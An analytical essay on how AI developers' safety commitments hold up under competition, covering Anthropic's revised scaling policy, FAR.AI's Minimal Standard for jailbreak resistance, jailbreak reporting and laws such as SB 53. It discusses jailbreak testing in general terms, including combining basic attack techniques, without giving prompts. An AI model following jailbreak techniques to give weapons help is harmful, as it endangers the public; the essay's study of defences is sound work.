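Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. One executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic added that some safeguards it had in mind for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report which found that the highest standard for protecting a model's weights was not currently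 achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The new policy commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. But if a careless competitor is close behind, neither commitment applies. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it chooses, but outside those two situations it is no longer required to do so.

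Anthropic says it will keep safeguards at least as strong as those it introduced with Opus 4, whatever its competitors do. A model that could help a team of experts make a new kind of biological weapon is more worrying. For such a model, Anthropic recommends that every developer make reliable jailbreaks unlikely even for well-funded attackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more subjects. It designed the existing protections with less capable attackers in mind, so it is promising less than it believes the industry needs.

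Anthropic also decides where the threshold lies. It revised the definition of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons on 26 May 2026, and two weeks later it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it judged to be below the threshold. Anthropic says the revision was meant to track the real danger better, and there is no evidence that it was made to suit the new models. But outsiders will find it hard to check that judgement when the same company writes the definition, runs the tests and sells the product.

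The change has some merit. Under pressure, a company might have broken the old pledge anyway, or avoided it by always judging its models to be just below the threshold. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its risks every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it. The reports should make gaps in its protections easier to see, though they won't close them.

### What makes lagging developers act

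Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was still easy to jailbreak in July 2026, so a company can evidently adopt a similar policy without matching the safeguards.

A serious incident is more persuasive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's early results added urgency to the company's work on safeguards during training. But the break-in had already harmed another company, and waiting for a similar incident involving biological weapons would be too dangerous.

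Outside testers can sometimes provide the warning more cheaply, which is a good reason to make jailbreaks easier to report, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. But better reporting won't help much if a company already knows about a weakness and has decided it isn't worth paying to fix.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is aimed at companies like that. To meet version 1.0, a developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that, for a set of common jailbreaks, no known or easily found example reliably yields practical help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends checking a model's reasoning and internal signals as well as its inputs and outputs, and testing jailbreaks in combination. Since these methods are public and already in use, a company that fails to meet the standard can't credibly claim that the problem is unsolved.

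Passing the standard is much less informative than failing it. Like FAR.AI's tests, the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model. An attacker can also combine FAR.AI's basic techniques in more than 100 million ways. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all failed, about 3 in every 1,000 could plausibly still work. That would mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks, though many would be near-copies of each other.

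A standard based on what the leading developers already do would mainly help other developers build defences faster. It can't make anyone prepare for a danger that the leaders haven't prepared for. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could also use it to decide which models to test most closely. Requiring the standard in public contracts would have little influence on a developer that sells only to consumers or gives its model away.

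Legal requirements apply to more companies. According to Anthropic's February post, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have begun to make leading developers write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's act, as passed in 2024, also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack and to reduce serious risks.

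A duty to publish a plan doesn't require a company to withstand any particular jailbreak. A company could describe its safeguards accurately and still have weak ones, although customers and journalists would notice the weakness more easily. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer doesn't follow its own plan. This gives a company a reason to keep its promises, but also to promise less. And the fine is small compared with what a leading developer could earn by releasing a model a few weeks early.
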